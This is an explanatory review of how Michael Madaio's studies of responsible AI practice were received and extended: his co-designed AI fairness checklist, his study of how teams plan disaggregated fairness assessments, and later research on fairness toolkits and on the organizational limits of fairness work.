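# The reception and influence of Michael Madaio's studies of responsible AI practice

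## The 2020 fairness checklist study and its first reception

Responsible AI is the work people do inside organizations to find, measure and reduce the harms that AI systems may cause. Much of it concerns fairness-related harms, which fall unequally on groups of people. For example, a hiring system might recommend some demographic groups more often than others, or a speech recognizer might make more mistakes with some accents. Michael Madaio studies how AI practitioners, meaning anyone who helps build or ship such systems, do this work. He taught in a public high school before earning a PhD in human-computer interaction at Carnegie Mellon University. He worked at Microsoft Research first as an intern and then as a postdoctoral researcher. He is now a Senior Research Scientist at Google Research, according to its page *Michael Madaio*.

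Later researchers have cited, extended and criticized two of Madaio's studies with Microsoft colleagues. In the first, *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) worked with practitioners to design a checklist of steps and questions that prompt a team to consider fairness at each stage of building an AI system. The second, from 2022, is about how teams plan fairness assessments.

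### From principles to checklists

By 2020 companies, governments and international bodies had published many statements of AI principles. Jobin and colleagues had surveyed 84 of them and found that they converged on a few ideas, including fairness, accountability, transparency and privacy. Madaio and colleagues argued that such statements are too abstract to act on. An engineer who agrees that a system should be fair still does not know which dataset to choose. Two teams can accept the same principle and put it into practice in incompatible ways, and the general wording hides the disagreement. A principle may also leave a practitioner with duties to several groups, without guidance for when those groups want different things. The distance between an organization's published principles and what its teams do is usually called the principles-to-practice gap.

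Several organizations tried to close the gap with checklists. DrivenData, a technology company, published Deon for data scientists, and the UK's Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport produced a Data Ethics Workbook. Madaio and colleagues reviewed these and others and criticized them. Most items were yes-or-no questions, which make a contested judgment look like simple compliance, and many of the lists rested on the assumption that an individual could settle such judgments by technical means. Apart from a list that Cramer and colleagues had made for recommendations at Spotify, few seemed to have been written with practitioners' help.

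That last point worried the researchers because of what had happened in aviation and surgery. A series of airline crashes in the 1980s, in which crews had misused their checklists, led to research on how pilots used them. Manufacturers had often written the lists, and airlines seldom adapted them to their own procedures. Pilots skipped or combined items when they thought another check covered them, and so missed critical actions. Surgeons at first refused to use checklists at all. Borchard and colleagues reviewed the surgical evidence and found that checklists were used more and worked better when the staff concerned helped design and introduce them. Where surgical checklists were adopted, part of the benefit was that nurses felt more able to raise safety concerns and surgeons were more likely to listen.

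Madaio and colleagues took structural engineering, rather than aviation, as the closer model for a fairness checklist. A pilot's checklist is mostly a memory aid for things everyone knows in advance, such as that the landing gear must be down. Fairness is rarely like that, because the people concerned may disagree about what is fair and nobody can list every risk beforehand. In structural engineering, a checklist is meant to ensure that the parties have met and discussed the risks, including those no one could have listed at the start. In *Checklists and Principles and Values, Oh My!*, an episode of the podcast Radical AI, Madaio gave the example of soil that differs from what the engineers expected when they drew up the plans, so that the people designing the foundation need to talk to the people surveying the ground.

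The analogy to structural engineering fits fairness work well, but it is weak evidence that checklists would help. Madaio and colleagues concede that there is little research on whether structural engineering checklists work, and that it is typically limited to simulations. The well-studied checklists come from aviation and surgery, where the same steps recur and people can know them beforehand. The researchers thought fairness work lacked such steps.

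### How the researchers built the checklist

The 48 practitioners came from 12 technology companies and were working on 37 products, services or consulting engagements. Fifteen were product or program managers and thirteen were data scientists or machine learning engineers; the rest were designers, software engineers, researchers, consultants and content editors. The researchers began with 14 interviews of 60 to 90 minutes about how people currently found and fixed fairness problems and what they would want from a checklist. They showed interviewees a surgical checklist as an example but no AI fairness checklist, so their own draft could not steer the answers.

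Meanwhile two of the researchers and other Microsoft colleagues wrote that draft from existing checklists and earlier research. They took it to 38 people in two rounds of 90-minute workshops: 8 sessions with 19 participants, then 19 sessions with 21, so two people must have come to both rounds. Participants saw all the items on a wall, in columns by stage. They stuck up notes suggesting changes, additions and removals, and put colored dots on items their team would find especially easy or hard. After the first round, the researchers revised the list and drew storyboards of teams using it well and badly. In the second round, they showed participants the storyboards in quick succession to collect reactions, and had them draw their own. Then they revised the list again.

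The finished checklist divides work on a system into six stages. In "Envision," the team decides what the system is for and whom it could harm. In "Define," it chooses the architecture, the datasets and the criteria for judging fairness. "Prototype" and "Build" involve nearly the same work, first on a trial version and then on the version the team plans to ship. In both, the team makes and documents the datasets and the system, tests the system against its criteria, and runs user tests with results broken down by group. In "Launch," it sets up channels for feedback and a procedure for withdrawing the system if unforeseen harm appears. After release, in "Evolve," the team keeps checking who uses the system and where, whether it still meets the criteria, and whether social expectations have changed. For each stage, the checklist suggests moments to do the work, such as a design review or a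 go/no-go discussion, which researchers on medical checklists call pause points.

The first item in Madaio and colleagues' *AI Fairness Checklist*, which Microsoft released, has three parts. Suppose a city wants a model to rank buildings for fire inspection, a kind of system Madaio had worked on with the Atlanta fire department.

In part (a), the team describes the system's purpose, where it will run, who will use it or be affected by it (inspectors, owners and tenants, and the demographic groups among them), how each group could benefit, and which regulations apply. The team also considers whether the system should exist and, if so, whether it should use AI.

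In part (b), the team goes through the types of harm: unfair allocation of opportunities or resources, worse quality of service, stereotyping, denigration, and over- or underrepresentation. Madaio told Radical AI that in Atlanta, a commercial real estate dataset with information about sprinklers made the predictions more accurate but covered only some properties, and that historically, wealthier communities are often the ones with such data. At this point, a team would write down that the model may serve poorer districts worse. It would then weigh that harm against the expected benefits, and consider who gains or loses power because of the system and which benefits the team would give up to reduce the harm.

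In part (c) the team changes the plan, perhaps by collecting the missing data or by leaving the dataset out. If no change would be enough, the team records why, draws up a contingency plan and considers abandoning the project. The checklist sets no pass mark. Under the next item the team consults the people affected, including on whether they would prefer that the system not exist.

### What the practitioners told them

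Participants described their fairness work as ad hoc. One software engineer said the team had no process or tools for it; occasionally an engineer noticed something that looked unfair, and colleagues discussed it and found a fix. Many said problems came to light because the right people sat near each other or met in the hallway. The work depended on a few committed individuals, who suffered for it. With no set time for objections, the only way to raise one was to be, as one participant put it, "this annoying squeaky wheel". Another said, "I get paid to go fast." A designer recalled a panel of senior employees telling a room full of junior designers to do the ethical thing and not worry about their careers, advice that is easier to give from a senior position. Madaio added in the Radical AI interview that the people who always ended up asking about fairness were often members of marginalized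 groups, who felt their organizations were tokenizing them.

Participants thought a checklist could help here. If the official process includes a question about fairness, the person who asks it is doing their job rather than making trouble. One product manager pointed out that overloaded teams, even well-intentioned ones, first drop whatever isn't official. Another cited accessibility as a precedent, saying that once a checklist existed, one person's request was enough to start a review, and teams held back products with accessibility problems that they would previously have shipped.

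They attached conditions, however. The items have to fit into meetings that teams already hold. Teams also need templates and examples; Madaio and colleagues note that the World Health Organization issued a much larger packet of guidance with its 19-item surgical checklist. Managers need room to tailor the items, because a startup may have no formal process to attach them to, and a consultant may lose track of a system once the customer has it. Finally, many participants thought a checklist would turn ad hoc effort into routine only if executives made fairness a priority and included it in the goals by which the company judges its teams.

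Participants doubted some checklist items more than others. Most thought that consulting a wide range of affected people would be hard because they lacked resources and even suitable research methods. Several said that their teams tracked revenue, speed and user adoption after release but never fairness, even when they had assessed fairness before release. The researchers kept items on both consultation and monitoring after release, and called for research on how to carry them out.

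Participants also raised the main objections to the approach. One of the data scientists and engineers warned that with "highly procedural processes we wind up with really procedural understandings of fairness". Another recalled that people working on software security had ticked off a compliance list and wrongly believed they were safe. Both were worried about what critics of checklists call compliance framing, which treats ethics as done once every box is ticked. A product manager expected any numerical target to be easy to game.

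The researchers responded by writing items with verbs such as "scrutinize" instead of yes-or-no questions, telling teams to define their own fairness criteria, and setting no thresholds. Hanna Wallach, one of the four authors, said in Microsoft Research's *Fairness and interpretability in AI* that the omission was deliberate, and called the checklist a "thought infrastructure". In the checklist's introduction, the researchers warn that completing the items will not guarantee fairness.

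It is not clear that wording can do this much. A hurried team can tick "scrutinize" as quickly as "yes", and without thresholds an outsider cannot tell from a finished list how carefully the team looked. There is also a tension in the interviews that neither the design nor Madaio and colleagues' paper resolves. Participants wanted numbers that would get an executive's attention, but not numbers that teams would chase. The same product manager who feared gaming also complained that fairness work was hard to justify because it moved none of the company's top-line metrics.

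These findings all rest on what participants said. The researchers recruited through mailing lists, social media and their contacts at technology companies, and asked people to forward the message. Those who responded probably care more about fairness than their colleagues do, so the study is better evidence of the problems advocates face than of how many advocates there are. Everyone took part as someone who works on AI systems, not as a member of a community those systems affect. Most importantly, the researchers did not follow any team using the checklist on a real project or measure its effect on any product. They established that practitioners who looked at a draft and some storyboards believed a checklist could help under certain conditions. Madaio and colleagues called the work a first step and said they would run pilots with teams. A later study of teams adapting the checklist was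 part of that plan.

### The first reception

Madaio and colleagues won a Best Paper Award at CHI 2020, the leading academic conference on human-computer interaction. The award suggests that other researchers valued the work, as would a high citation count. But a citation count treats a passing mention, a study that gives the checklist to a team, and an attack on the idea of ethics checklists as equal, and it doesn't measure use inside companies.

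The trade press claimed more for the study than the researchers had. ETCentric, in *Microsoft Research Leads Team to Author AI Ethics Checklist* (2020), credited the list to almost 50 engineers, though only 18 of the 48 participants were engineers or data scientists. Biometric Update, in *Building a practical solution to ethics in AI code is possible*, wrongly described the workshops as having tested whether anyone could make ethics principles useful and shown that it was possible.

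Wallach told Microsoft Research that people kept asking for a software tool that would make systems fair at the press of a button but actually wanted a framework for thinking. The Microsoft researchers meant the checklist to be used alongside other resources, such as Fairlearn, an open-source Python package for assessing and reducing certain kinds of unfairness.

Microsoft's later descriptions of the checklist dropped some of this caution. On a February 2021 project page that linked to the latest version, Microsoft Research's *AI Fairness Checklist* (2021), the company's staff credited checklists in aviation, medicine and structural engineering with "well-documented success". The paper had conceded that there was little research on the engineering checklists. On its UK industry blog, Microsoft put the checklist first in a list of fairness tools, just below the remark that checklists are "a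 great way to ensure we stay fair", a reading that the checklist's introduction warns against.

Anne Boily, a political scientist who specialized in AI ethics, read the paper more closely in a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (Boily, 2021). Boily treated the checklist as a prompt for dialogue and repeated the participant's warning about procedural understandings of fairness. Boily also likened the researchers' outlook to that of value pluralists such as Isaiah Berlin, for whom some values conflict in ways that no procedure can remove, and suggested prudence as a guide for team discussions. The summary is sympathetic and adds some philosophy but no new evidence. Boily's claim that the proposal "guarantees a great honesty" in AI development goes further than the study allows. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2022) reprinted the summary in the sixth volume of its State of AI Ethics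 Report.

Madaio was less hopeful than the company was on its web pages. He told Radical AI that he would love to see technology companies slow down and consult people before a launch, but that large companies follow profit. He looked to regulation and to pressure from the public and employees to change their conduct. He also wanted teams to have an "exit ramp", a point at which they could consult the people affected and decide not to build the system, even after investing in it. One of the hosts told listeners afterwards that the workshops had involved people harmed by AI systems, but the participants were people who build them. When the hosts asked how development teams would put the paper into practice, Madaio said the question was crucial and still open.

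## Fairness assessments and toolkits, 2021–2022

Under the 2020 checklist, a team chooses its own fairness criteria and tests its system against them. This usually requires a disaggregated evaluation, which measures the system's performance separately for each group of people instead of only on average. Madaio's second study with Microsoft colleagues examined how teams plan these evaluations. Around the same time, other researchers studied the software practitioners use to run them.

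### What an average can hide

In an invented example, a speech recognizer gets 95% of spoken commands right. Its accuracy is 97% for nine tenths of its users and 77% for the remaining tenth, who have a different accent. The average is accurate (0.9 × 97 + 0.1 × 77 = 95), but the smaller group gets errors on 23 commands in a hundred, compared with 3 for the larger group. If engineers then raise the larger group's accuracy to 98% but not the smaller group's, the average rises to 95.9%, which looks like progress for everyone.

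*Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) cites the Gender Shades study, which found that three commercial gender classifiers made more errors on darker-skinned women than on women or darker-skinned people as a whole. Testing by gender or skin tone alone would have understated the problem. Koenecke and colleagues found that five commercial speech recognizers made many more errors for Black speakers than for white speakers. Because both groups spoke the same word sequences, the researchers could be fairly sure that the fault lay in the part of each system that models sound rather than language.

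The idea is simple, but designing an evaluation is difficult. A face-identification system, for instance, works only on faces that a detection system has already found, so a team that tests it only on those faces will miss everyone the detector overlooked. Barocas and colleagues also separate exploratory evaluations, which look for possible gaps, from confirmatory ones, which test a stated hypothesis and must account for everything else that affects performance, such as lighting. They think most of the famous evaluations are exploratory.

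Outsiders carried out many of those evaluations, usually after the product was on sale. Outsiders may be more credible, but they can usually see only a system's outputs. A development team knows how its system works and can test it before release. Madaio and colleagues wanted to find out what such teams do when they plan a test.

### How teams planned their assessments

For *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (2022), Madaio, Egede and colleagues worked with 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies. They interviewed a manager on each team, and then a researcher led the team through two 90-minute workshops that followed the questions set out by Barocas and colleagues. Two of the researchers, Hanna Wallach and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, had worked on both the Barocas paper and the checklist. Each team had to decide what good performance meant, where people would use the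 system, which groups might fare worst, what data the test needed, and how to judge the results. Seven of the ten teams finished both phases.

The researchers encouraged participants to continue planning during the two to six weeks between their team's workshops, but none of the teams did. Lack of interest is an unlikely explanation, since the participants were volunteers and the researchers had recruited some of them through message boards about AI fairness.

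Most teams had no standard measure of good performance. Speech-to-text has one, the share of words the system gets wrong, but text prediction does not. A participant on one text prediction team said the company judged features by how often people accepted the suggestions, and that "usage is not a success metric". A group that accepts fewer suggestions than another may or may not be badly served by the system. The team had therefore invented measures of output quality, including how catastrophic the failures were. Other teams that invented measures could not agree on whether to use them. *Fairness Practices in Industry* (2025) reports a similar problem among 11 interviewees who worked on recommender systems at large companies and relied more on intuitive metrics than on academic ones.

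Disagreements over metrics were often disagreements about what the product was for. One team was building a fraud detector for companies that run money-transfer platforms. The fraud detection side wanted the model to be as strict as possible, while the business side didn't want it to label almost every client a fraudster. One team member said it nearly came to "a literal fight", and the team eventually gave in to the commercial view. The dispute wasn't about fairness, and the people whose transfers the system might wrongly flag had no part in it. When the team had to choose a fairness metric in the workshop, it couldn't do so without going back to the same two parties.

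Participants knew they needed help identifying which groups were at risk. They wanted to consult experts and people with first-hand experience, such as speakers of underrepresented dialects, but their teams mostly talked to customers and users, often only to get feedback on an existing system. Without other sources, participants suggested relying on the backgrounds of their own team members. One manager pointed out that the harms the team was looking for might not be the harms its customers were experiencing. Pressure to launch quickly in many countries and languages at once made consultation even harder.

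Even when teams knew which groups to study, they seldom had the data. Evaluating a system by age or race requires that information about each person, and company privacy rules kept teams from collecting it. One participant doubted that the company had any approved way to collect it. Several teams considered asking fellow employees to volunteer their details, but participants pointed out that such data would come mostly from people who write and talk like those who built the system, and that one team's data would be nearly all in English.

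### Which groups came first

Each team listed many more affected groups than one evaluation could cover, so the researchers asked which should come first. This question prompted more discussion than any other part of the workshops. Madaio and colleagues sort the answers into four kinds and argue that all four can make existing inequalities worse.

Some participants wanted to start with the most severe harms, but they had no contact with the people harmed and would have had to guess at severity. One proposed multiplying the harm by the share of users in the group. This method can favor a larger group even when the harm to a smaller one is far more severe. In an invented example, a harm rated 9 out of 10 that affects 1,000 people scores 9,000, while a harm rated 2 that affects 50,000 people scores 100,000.

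Others wanted to begin where they already had data or where a fix would be easy. A manager on the text prediction team recalled that the team could quickly fix poor performance for British English. Madaio and colleagues argue that British English speakers are unlikely to get especially bad results and that AI systems do not typically marginalize them. A team that starts there can report a success while people with worse service wait. But the easiest choice does not always favor people who are already well served. A team whose product identified skills in résumés gave top priority to people who dictate their résumés, because it was already working with an accessibility group. Convenience led to a sensible choice in that case only because someone had made the contact earlier.

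Fear of bad publicity also had mixed effects. The text prediction team asked how much poor service for British English speakers would damage the company's image. One member then ranked speakers of African-American language higher on both severity of harm and publicity. In this case, concern about publicity raised the priority of a marginalized group, but it does so only for groups whose complaints can spread. People who don't use social media, or whose posts few others read, become a lower priority however much the system harms them.

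The last consideration was what customers and markets wanted. The fraud detection team let its customer, which was the platform rather than the person sending money, define the best metric. The platforms wanted fewer fraud flags, which arguably also protected innocent senders. But a lower total doesn't show whose transfers the system still flags by mistake, and a platform that looks at revenue has most reason to care about errors that affect its most valuable clients. A member of the team said that if an organization talks only about business performance, the project will prioritize the groups that matter most to the business.

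Participants on almost every team said that their companies ranked markets in tiers and launched in the top tier first. For the text prediction team, the top tier was English in the United States and Canada. A participant on that team said that if the product makes people more productive and reaches a third-tier language two years late, the gap between speakers of that language and English speakers widens in the meantime. If fairness testing follows the same schedule, speakers of third-tier languages also wait longer for anyone to check how well the product works for them.

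Madaio and colleagues heard these priorities in planning sessions but did not track which groups the teams later tested. The study therefore shows how ordinary business reasoning could lead teams to focus an evaluation on people who are already well served, but it does not measure how often this happens. Six of the seven workshop teams built language technologies, so the emphasis on dialects and markets may be less typical of other fields, such as medical imaging.

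Participants asked their companies for a general list of groups to check and for shared datasets. The researchers were skeptical, since a company that ranks its markets by value may well choose the groups on its list the same way. Several teams also described a vicious cycle in which leaders wanted evidence of unfair performance before they would pay for an evaluation, but only the evaluation could provide that evidence. Practitioners had said in 2020 that fairness work needed executive support, and this cycle was one reason good arguments might fail to win it. Madaio returned to the subject in *Pragmatic Fairness* (Smith, Madaio and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with 21 fairness experts from universities and industry about how business constraints shape evaluations.

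### Watching people use the software

A fairness toolkit, in the narrow sense, is software for measuring and reducing unfairness in AI systems. By 2021 there were several free ones, and researchers had begun to ask whether they suited their intended users. Lee and Singh (2021), in *The Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits*, assessed six of them and interviewed and surveyed practitioners about the toolkits' strengths and weaknesses. Richardson, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Fairness in Practice*, had 20 practitioners use toolkits to make critical decisions in a simulated scenario. The toolkits strongly influenced those decisions, but participants saw much to improve in how the toolkits presented fairness results. The researchers also drew up a rubric for judging toolkits. Their paper lists the 2020 checklist study among its references but examines a different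 kind of aid.

Both teams relied on what practitioners told them in surveys and interviews. For *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022), Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues, including Lee and Singh, instead watched industry practitioners think aloud while trying out two toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. They then used an online survey to check how widely the findings held.

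Some participants removed or ignored sensitive features, such as sex, while working on the data. A model trained without a person's sex can still treat men and women differently, because other features, such as occupation, often carry much of the same information. Removing the column also makes it impossible to do a disaggregated evaluation, which would compare the model's accuracy for women and for men. The teams Madaio studied had struggled to get demographic data at all, whereas these participants had it and didn't use it.

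Some participants also changed the problem to suit the tool, turning regression (predicting a number) into classification (predicting a category). This can hide the unfairness a team is looking for. Suppose a model predicts every woman's salary $8,000 too low, and an engineer recasts it to predict only whether someone earns more than $50,000. The new version would show an error only for women whose predictions fell on the wrong side of $50,000. A woman who earns $90,000 and is predicted to earn $82,000 would count as a correct result. Participants also copied and pasted code, so code that ran without errors did not show that they understood the measure it computed.

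An interview would probably have missed much of this, because a practitioner who drops the sex column in good faith may tell an interviewer that the team takes care to avoid discrimination. Researchers can see the mistake only by watching the work. But a task that researchers set lacks the customers, launch dates and managers asking about market share that participants in Madaio's workshops kept bringing up.

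Deng and colleagues cite the 2020 checklist study when they propose that toolkits include built-in checklists, and they thank Madaio for feedback on their paper. They use the earlier work as a starting point for design and do not test it. The proposal makes sense given what they saw. A reminder that appears just as someone is about to delete the sex column could prevent that error, while a list pinned up in a meeting room might not. Building the checklist into a toolkit would also change its purpose, because Madaio and colleagues wrote their items to get people with different jobs talking to each other, and a prompt inside a coding tool reaches only one person. Deng and colleagues did not build such a checklist, so it is an open question whether it would still prompt discussion.

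The tools in a toolkit also need maintenance. *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?* (2025) covers 50 fairness projects on GitHub and reports that some are much better maintained than others.

### What toolkits ask for and what they support

Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2023) examined who toolkits are for in *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, which first appeared as a preprint in 2022. They counted worksheets, card decks and guides as toolkits, as well as software. The title alludes to James Scott's book *Seeing Like a State*, about how governments simplify local life to administer it. The researchers suspected that toolkits simplify ethics in a similar way, since a kit that anyone can use anywhere has to leave out most of what is particular to a workplace or a community.

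For "Seeing Like a Toolkit", Richmond Wong, Michael Madaio and Nick Merrill searched the web in mid-2021 as a practitioner might, with phrases such as "AI fairness toolkit", and followed up references in recent papers. They found 57 candidates and dropped 30, including classroom materials, toolkits for systems other than AI, and toolkits that few people seemed to use. They first coded the remaining 27 by who had made them, for whom and for what purpose. Each researcher then read a third of them closely, noting how the toolkits described ethics, whom they addressed, what work they required and what they assumed about the user's organization. Finally, the three sorted their notes into themes together.

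Most of the 27 toolkits came from technology companies, and 11 include open-source code. Many describe fairness as both a social and a technical problem, and urge users to involve affected communities, outside experts and colleagues in other roles. But they mostly provide technical help for an individual data scientist or engineer. One guide calls for "power-aware" community engagement but gives no method for it. Deon, an ethics checklist for data scientists, is based on the idea that developers have influence over how their work gets done, which is often untrue in a company with managers and deadlines. Only one toolkit, Design Ethically, offers resources for employees who want to organize at work. Another, the Algorithmic Equity Toolkit, gives community groups questions to ask officials and vendors.

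Wong and colleagues recommend that toolkits support non-technical work, help users engage people without technical training, and treat ethics as a matter for collective action. They draw on both of Madaio's Microsoft studies, citing the 2020 finding that employees feel pressure not to raise concerns, which counts against toolkits that simply tell everyone to speak up. They also use the 2022 study to caution against presenting ethics to executives as good for business, since business priorities may then decide which ethical problems get attention.

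Their evidence consists of documents, which show what a toolkit's makers expected of users. A skilled team might still fill the gaps by itself. The sample also leans toward technology companies and English-language material. Still, the main finding is hard to dismiss, because anyone can check whether the toolkits lack the instructions.

The 27 toolkits include Fairlearn, AI Fairness 360 and Deon, but not the checklist Madaio himself wrote with colleagues, although it seems to meet the paper's broad definition of a toolkit. The criticism that toolkits treat ethics as technical work for individuals does not apply to the checklist, because it is meant for team meetings and suggests a dozen times that the team consider abandoning development.

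The checklist does much worse on outside participation. Four of its six stages include a nearly identical instruction to "solicit input" from affected groups, subject experts and colleagues. It gives no guidance on how to find these people, what to offer them for their time or what to do when they disagree with each other. Wong and colleagues criticize other toolkits for omitting the same guidance.

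The checklist also offers little guidance on power inside the company. One item calls for escalating potential harms from sensitive or premature uses to leadership, but there is no advice for a team whose leaders hear the concern and decide to ship anyway. The designers could fairly answer that they meant the list as a starting point for each team to adapt, but the teams in the 2022 study had little of the time and authority needed to adapt it.

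## Research on fairness work inside organizations, 2021–2026

Practitioners in both of Madaio's Microsoft studies described obstacles that a better tool would not remove, such as launch deadlines, revenue targets, and leaders who wanted evidence of unfairness before they would pay for an evaluation. This suggests that incentives and authority limit fairness work more than a shortage of tools does. If so, teams that already have a tool should still get stuck, and the same tool should get more use once someone with power requires it. Several research groups have since published interviews with practitioners about their organizations that include examples of both.

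### Who does the work and what it earns them

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organizations, most of them in the United States, whose work on responsible AI directly affected products. The interviews took place in late 2019, before the checklist study came out, so the participants could not have been repeating its findings. The researchers cited the study as background, partly for the point that companies may not reward employees who push for change, but they did not use or test the checklist. One of the four researchers, Henriette Cramer of Spotify, had taught a conference tutorial on fairness in practice with two of the checklist's authors.

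Fourteen of the 26 participants worked on responsible AI alone, and 11 did it as volunteers, outside their official jobs. Volunteers had trouble fitting the work into their performance reviews, and some risked their own advancement. In several cases, a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models headed for release. Most organizations acted only under outside pressure, usually from the press. Some participants used this by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organization, found out.

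The researchers recruited participants through contacts and referrals, so these figures do not show what share of such work is unpaid across the industry. A few participants described stress, and some had left their organizations by October 2020, but Rakova and colleagues do not claim that the work caused them to leave.

Participants also struggled to show what they had achieved. Product teams count clicks, new users and lost customers, and practitioners had to restate their results in those terms even when the terms did not fit. Some thought misleading metrics were a bigger threat than having no metrics.

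In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) report an extreme case in which an intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to find evidence that the company would lose more money by leaving its platform unchanged than by slowing activity on it. The intern never saw evidence that strong, and without it the company kept favoring engagement. Teams in Madaio's 2022 study had faced similar demands for proof.

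### Asking about fairness and stopping a launch

Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, 21 of whom worked on AI ethics, and spent about 40 hours observing talks, conferences and webinars. They cite neither of Madaio's Microsoft studies, so any findings that agree with his count as independent evidence, although one of the four researchers worked at Google Research, as Madaio did by then. They contacted more than 150 people, but many declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, so the interviews may leave out the people who would have risked the most by taking part.

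Participants in the 2020 study hoped a checklist would make it normal to ask about fairness, but most of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed could already ask. They found product teams agreeable, and one said everyone was happy to help. Teams resisted, however, when a recommendation threatened the schedule. A former employee of a large company recalled the usual reply as "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." Ethics workers could not order a change, and another participant said that sometimes no vice president would support delaying a product.

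Ali and colleagues call these employees "ethics entrepreneurs" because they lack the authority to require changes and have to persuade others to make them. One avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help teams make a better product. Another found out who had the most influence on a team before presenting results. These tactics can work, but they depend on who is on the product team and on personal relationships, which companies break up when they reorganize. One intern had three bosses in three months and could not find out which projects others had already tried.

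The researchers explain the gap between principles and practice with the sociological idea of decoupling, in which an organization adopts a formal policy to satisfy outsiders while its daily work or its results barely change. A technology company can answer public criticism by publishing principles and hiring ethics staff but still promote people for launching products on time. On this view, little can change even if the ethics staff are sincere and their managers don't oppose them.

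One participant recommended fairness toolkits to engineers, who asked what score they had to reach, 80% or 85%. The toolkits could compare groups, but nobody had decided how large a difference was acceptable. More authority would only partly solve this problem, since participants also said there was no clear answer in the law or in research.

The lack of authority also exposed people to personal risk. One participant had started the AI ethics work at a previous company but left because anyone who spotted a problem near a launch would have had to act as a whistleblower, with no protection. Participants said the pressure fell hardest on colleagues from marginalized groups, who often felt they had to speak up because they had experienced discrimination. Madaio had made a similar observation in the Radical AI interview. Many participants mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose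 departure from Google made headlines in 2020.

These accounts come almost entirely from advocates, but Ali and colleagues made two small checks. They interviewed a director at a large company who had never needed to consult its fairness team and said that ethical problems rarely surfaced there, although academics had repeatedly criticized the company, including the director's part of it, for racially biased algorithms. The researchers also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. Six people are too few to support an estimate, but their answers suggest that many product managers may never meet an advocate.

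Participants did not expect a checklist to change a product by itself, but thought it could alert expert reviewers, who would then talk to the team. A few worked at companies that required an impact assessment at the start of development and committee approval for sensitive uses, and they usually liked this arrangement. Several groups at a workshop that Rakova and colleagues ran at a machine learning conference wanted a stronger power than any in Madaio's checklist. They proposed letting individual employees, oversight committees and board members veto an AI system, with nobody able to overrule them for other reasons.

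### Borrowing authority from the privacy team

Madaio was also the last author of Deng, Yildirim and colleagues' *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness* (2023). The researchers interviewed 17 practitioners and held five workshops, involving 23 people from 17 companies in total. All had worked on fairness with colleagues in other roles. The study extends both Microsoft studies by examining how people do fairness work despite the lack of resources and incentives found in 2020 and the reliance on unsuitable metrics found in 2022. Because Madaio co-wrote it, its agreement with those studies is not independent evidence.

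One data scientist wrote checklists to help product teams look for racial bias, but the company repeatedly refused to adopt them. However, every team had to complete a ten-question privacy assessment before launching an AI feature. The data scientist and a colleague made allies on the privacy team and added their fairness questions to that form. They no longer had to persuade anyone to answer the questions, and people from other teams who also wanted to work on fairness began to contact them.

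This case is the closest these studies come to testing the claim about authority. The company and the subject of the questions stayed the same, but teams had to answer the questions once they were part of a compulsory process. However, the case rests on one person's account. Deng and colleagues do not report how carefully teams answered or whether any product improved, and they do not link the data scientist's checklists to the Microsoft one. The case therefore shows how a fairness checklist can come into use at a company, but not that anyone adopted Madaio's.

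The researchers call this tactic "piggybacking". All the participants who used the privacy process worked at companies with at least 25,000 employees, and small firms may not have such a process. The data scientist doubted the arrangement would last and wanted leaders to fund fairness work in its own right.

Other participants took advantage of engineers' respect for numbers. One product manager scored each model feature from 1 to 10 and gave low scores to those with no fairness analysis, because "Engineers, they just don't like low scores". Another admitted that fairness figures lose much of the nuance. Practitioners in the 2020 study had been just as ambivalent about numbers.

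Participants spent much of their effort helping colleagues understand each other. Data scientists tended to judge a model by its outputs, while designers and product managers knew what worried customers but not how to turn those worries into a test. One product manager used regular team meetings to review the model's false positives and false negatives for each use of the product, so that everyone could agree on what to require. In the 2022 study, by contrast, some teams could not agree on a metric.

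Articulation work is the often unseen planning, adapting, assigning and negotiating that makes other work possible. At a small consulting start-up, a machine learning engineer wrote a crash course on fairness in their spare time, without pay, and it became standard training for new employees. Participants in one workshop agreed that leaders usually overlooked such efforts. Colleagues could be just as unaware of them. When a designer scheduled a second fairness workshop, a data scientist asked whether the first had already produced the answer.

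The advocates in this study were less isolated than many of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed, since they had found allies and taught their coworkers. But most of the work still fell to a few people. A research scientist described engineers walking out of meetings and leaving others to turn the discussion into practice. Deng and colleagues recommend that companies count this work in their performance goals, but they acknowledge that quantifying fairness creates other problems.

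### Teams without an advocate

The people in these three studies were mostly advocates, or at least had experience of fairness work. Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) recruited more widely for *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, requiring practical experience with AI but not with fairness. They interviewed 26 practitioners whose projects spanned 23 countries. Most worked in teams of 4 to 12 people. One said it was the first time they had heard of fairness. The researchers cite neither of Madaio's Microsoft studies, so their interviews are independent evidence on those findings, although they cite Rakova and colleagues, Deng and colleagues, and Madaio's later work on pragmatic fairness.

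When the interviewers asked how teams balanced fairness against performance, usability and deadlines, 16 of the 26 participants described leaving fairness out of the decision. Six treated it as negotiable, and four as a core value. These counts are approximate because two people are cited as examples of both leaving fairness out and negotiating over it. Sixteen participants also put product features ahead of fairness. One of them called fairness "a cherry on top of the cake", and another participant said, "we didn't have a requirement for fairness, so there wasn't a trade off". People usually want to sound fair in an interview, so teams may leave fairness out more often than participants reported.

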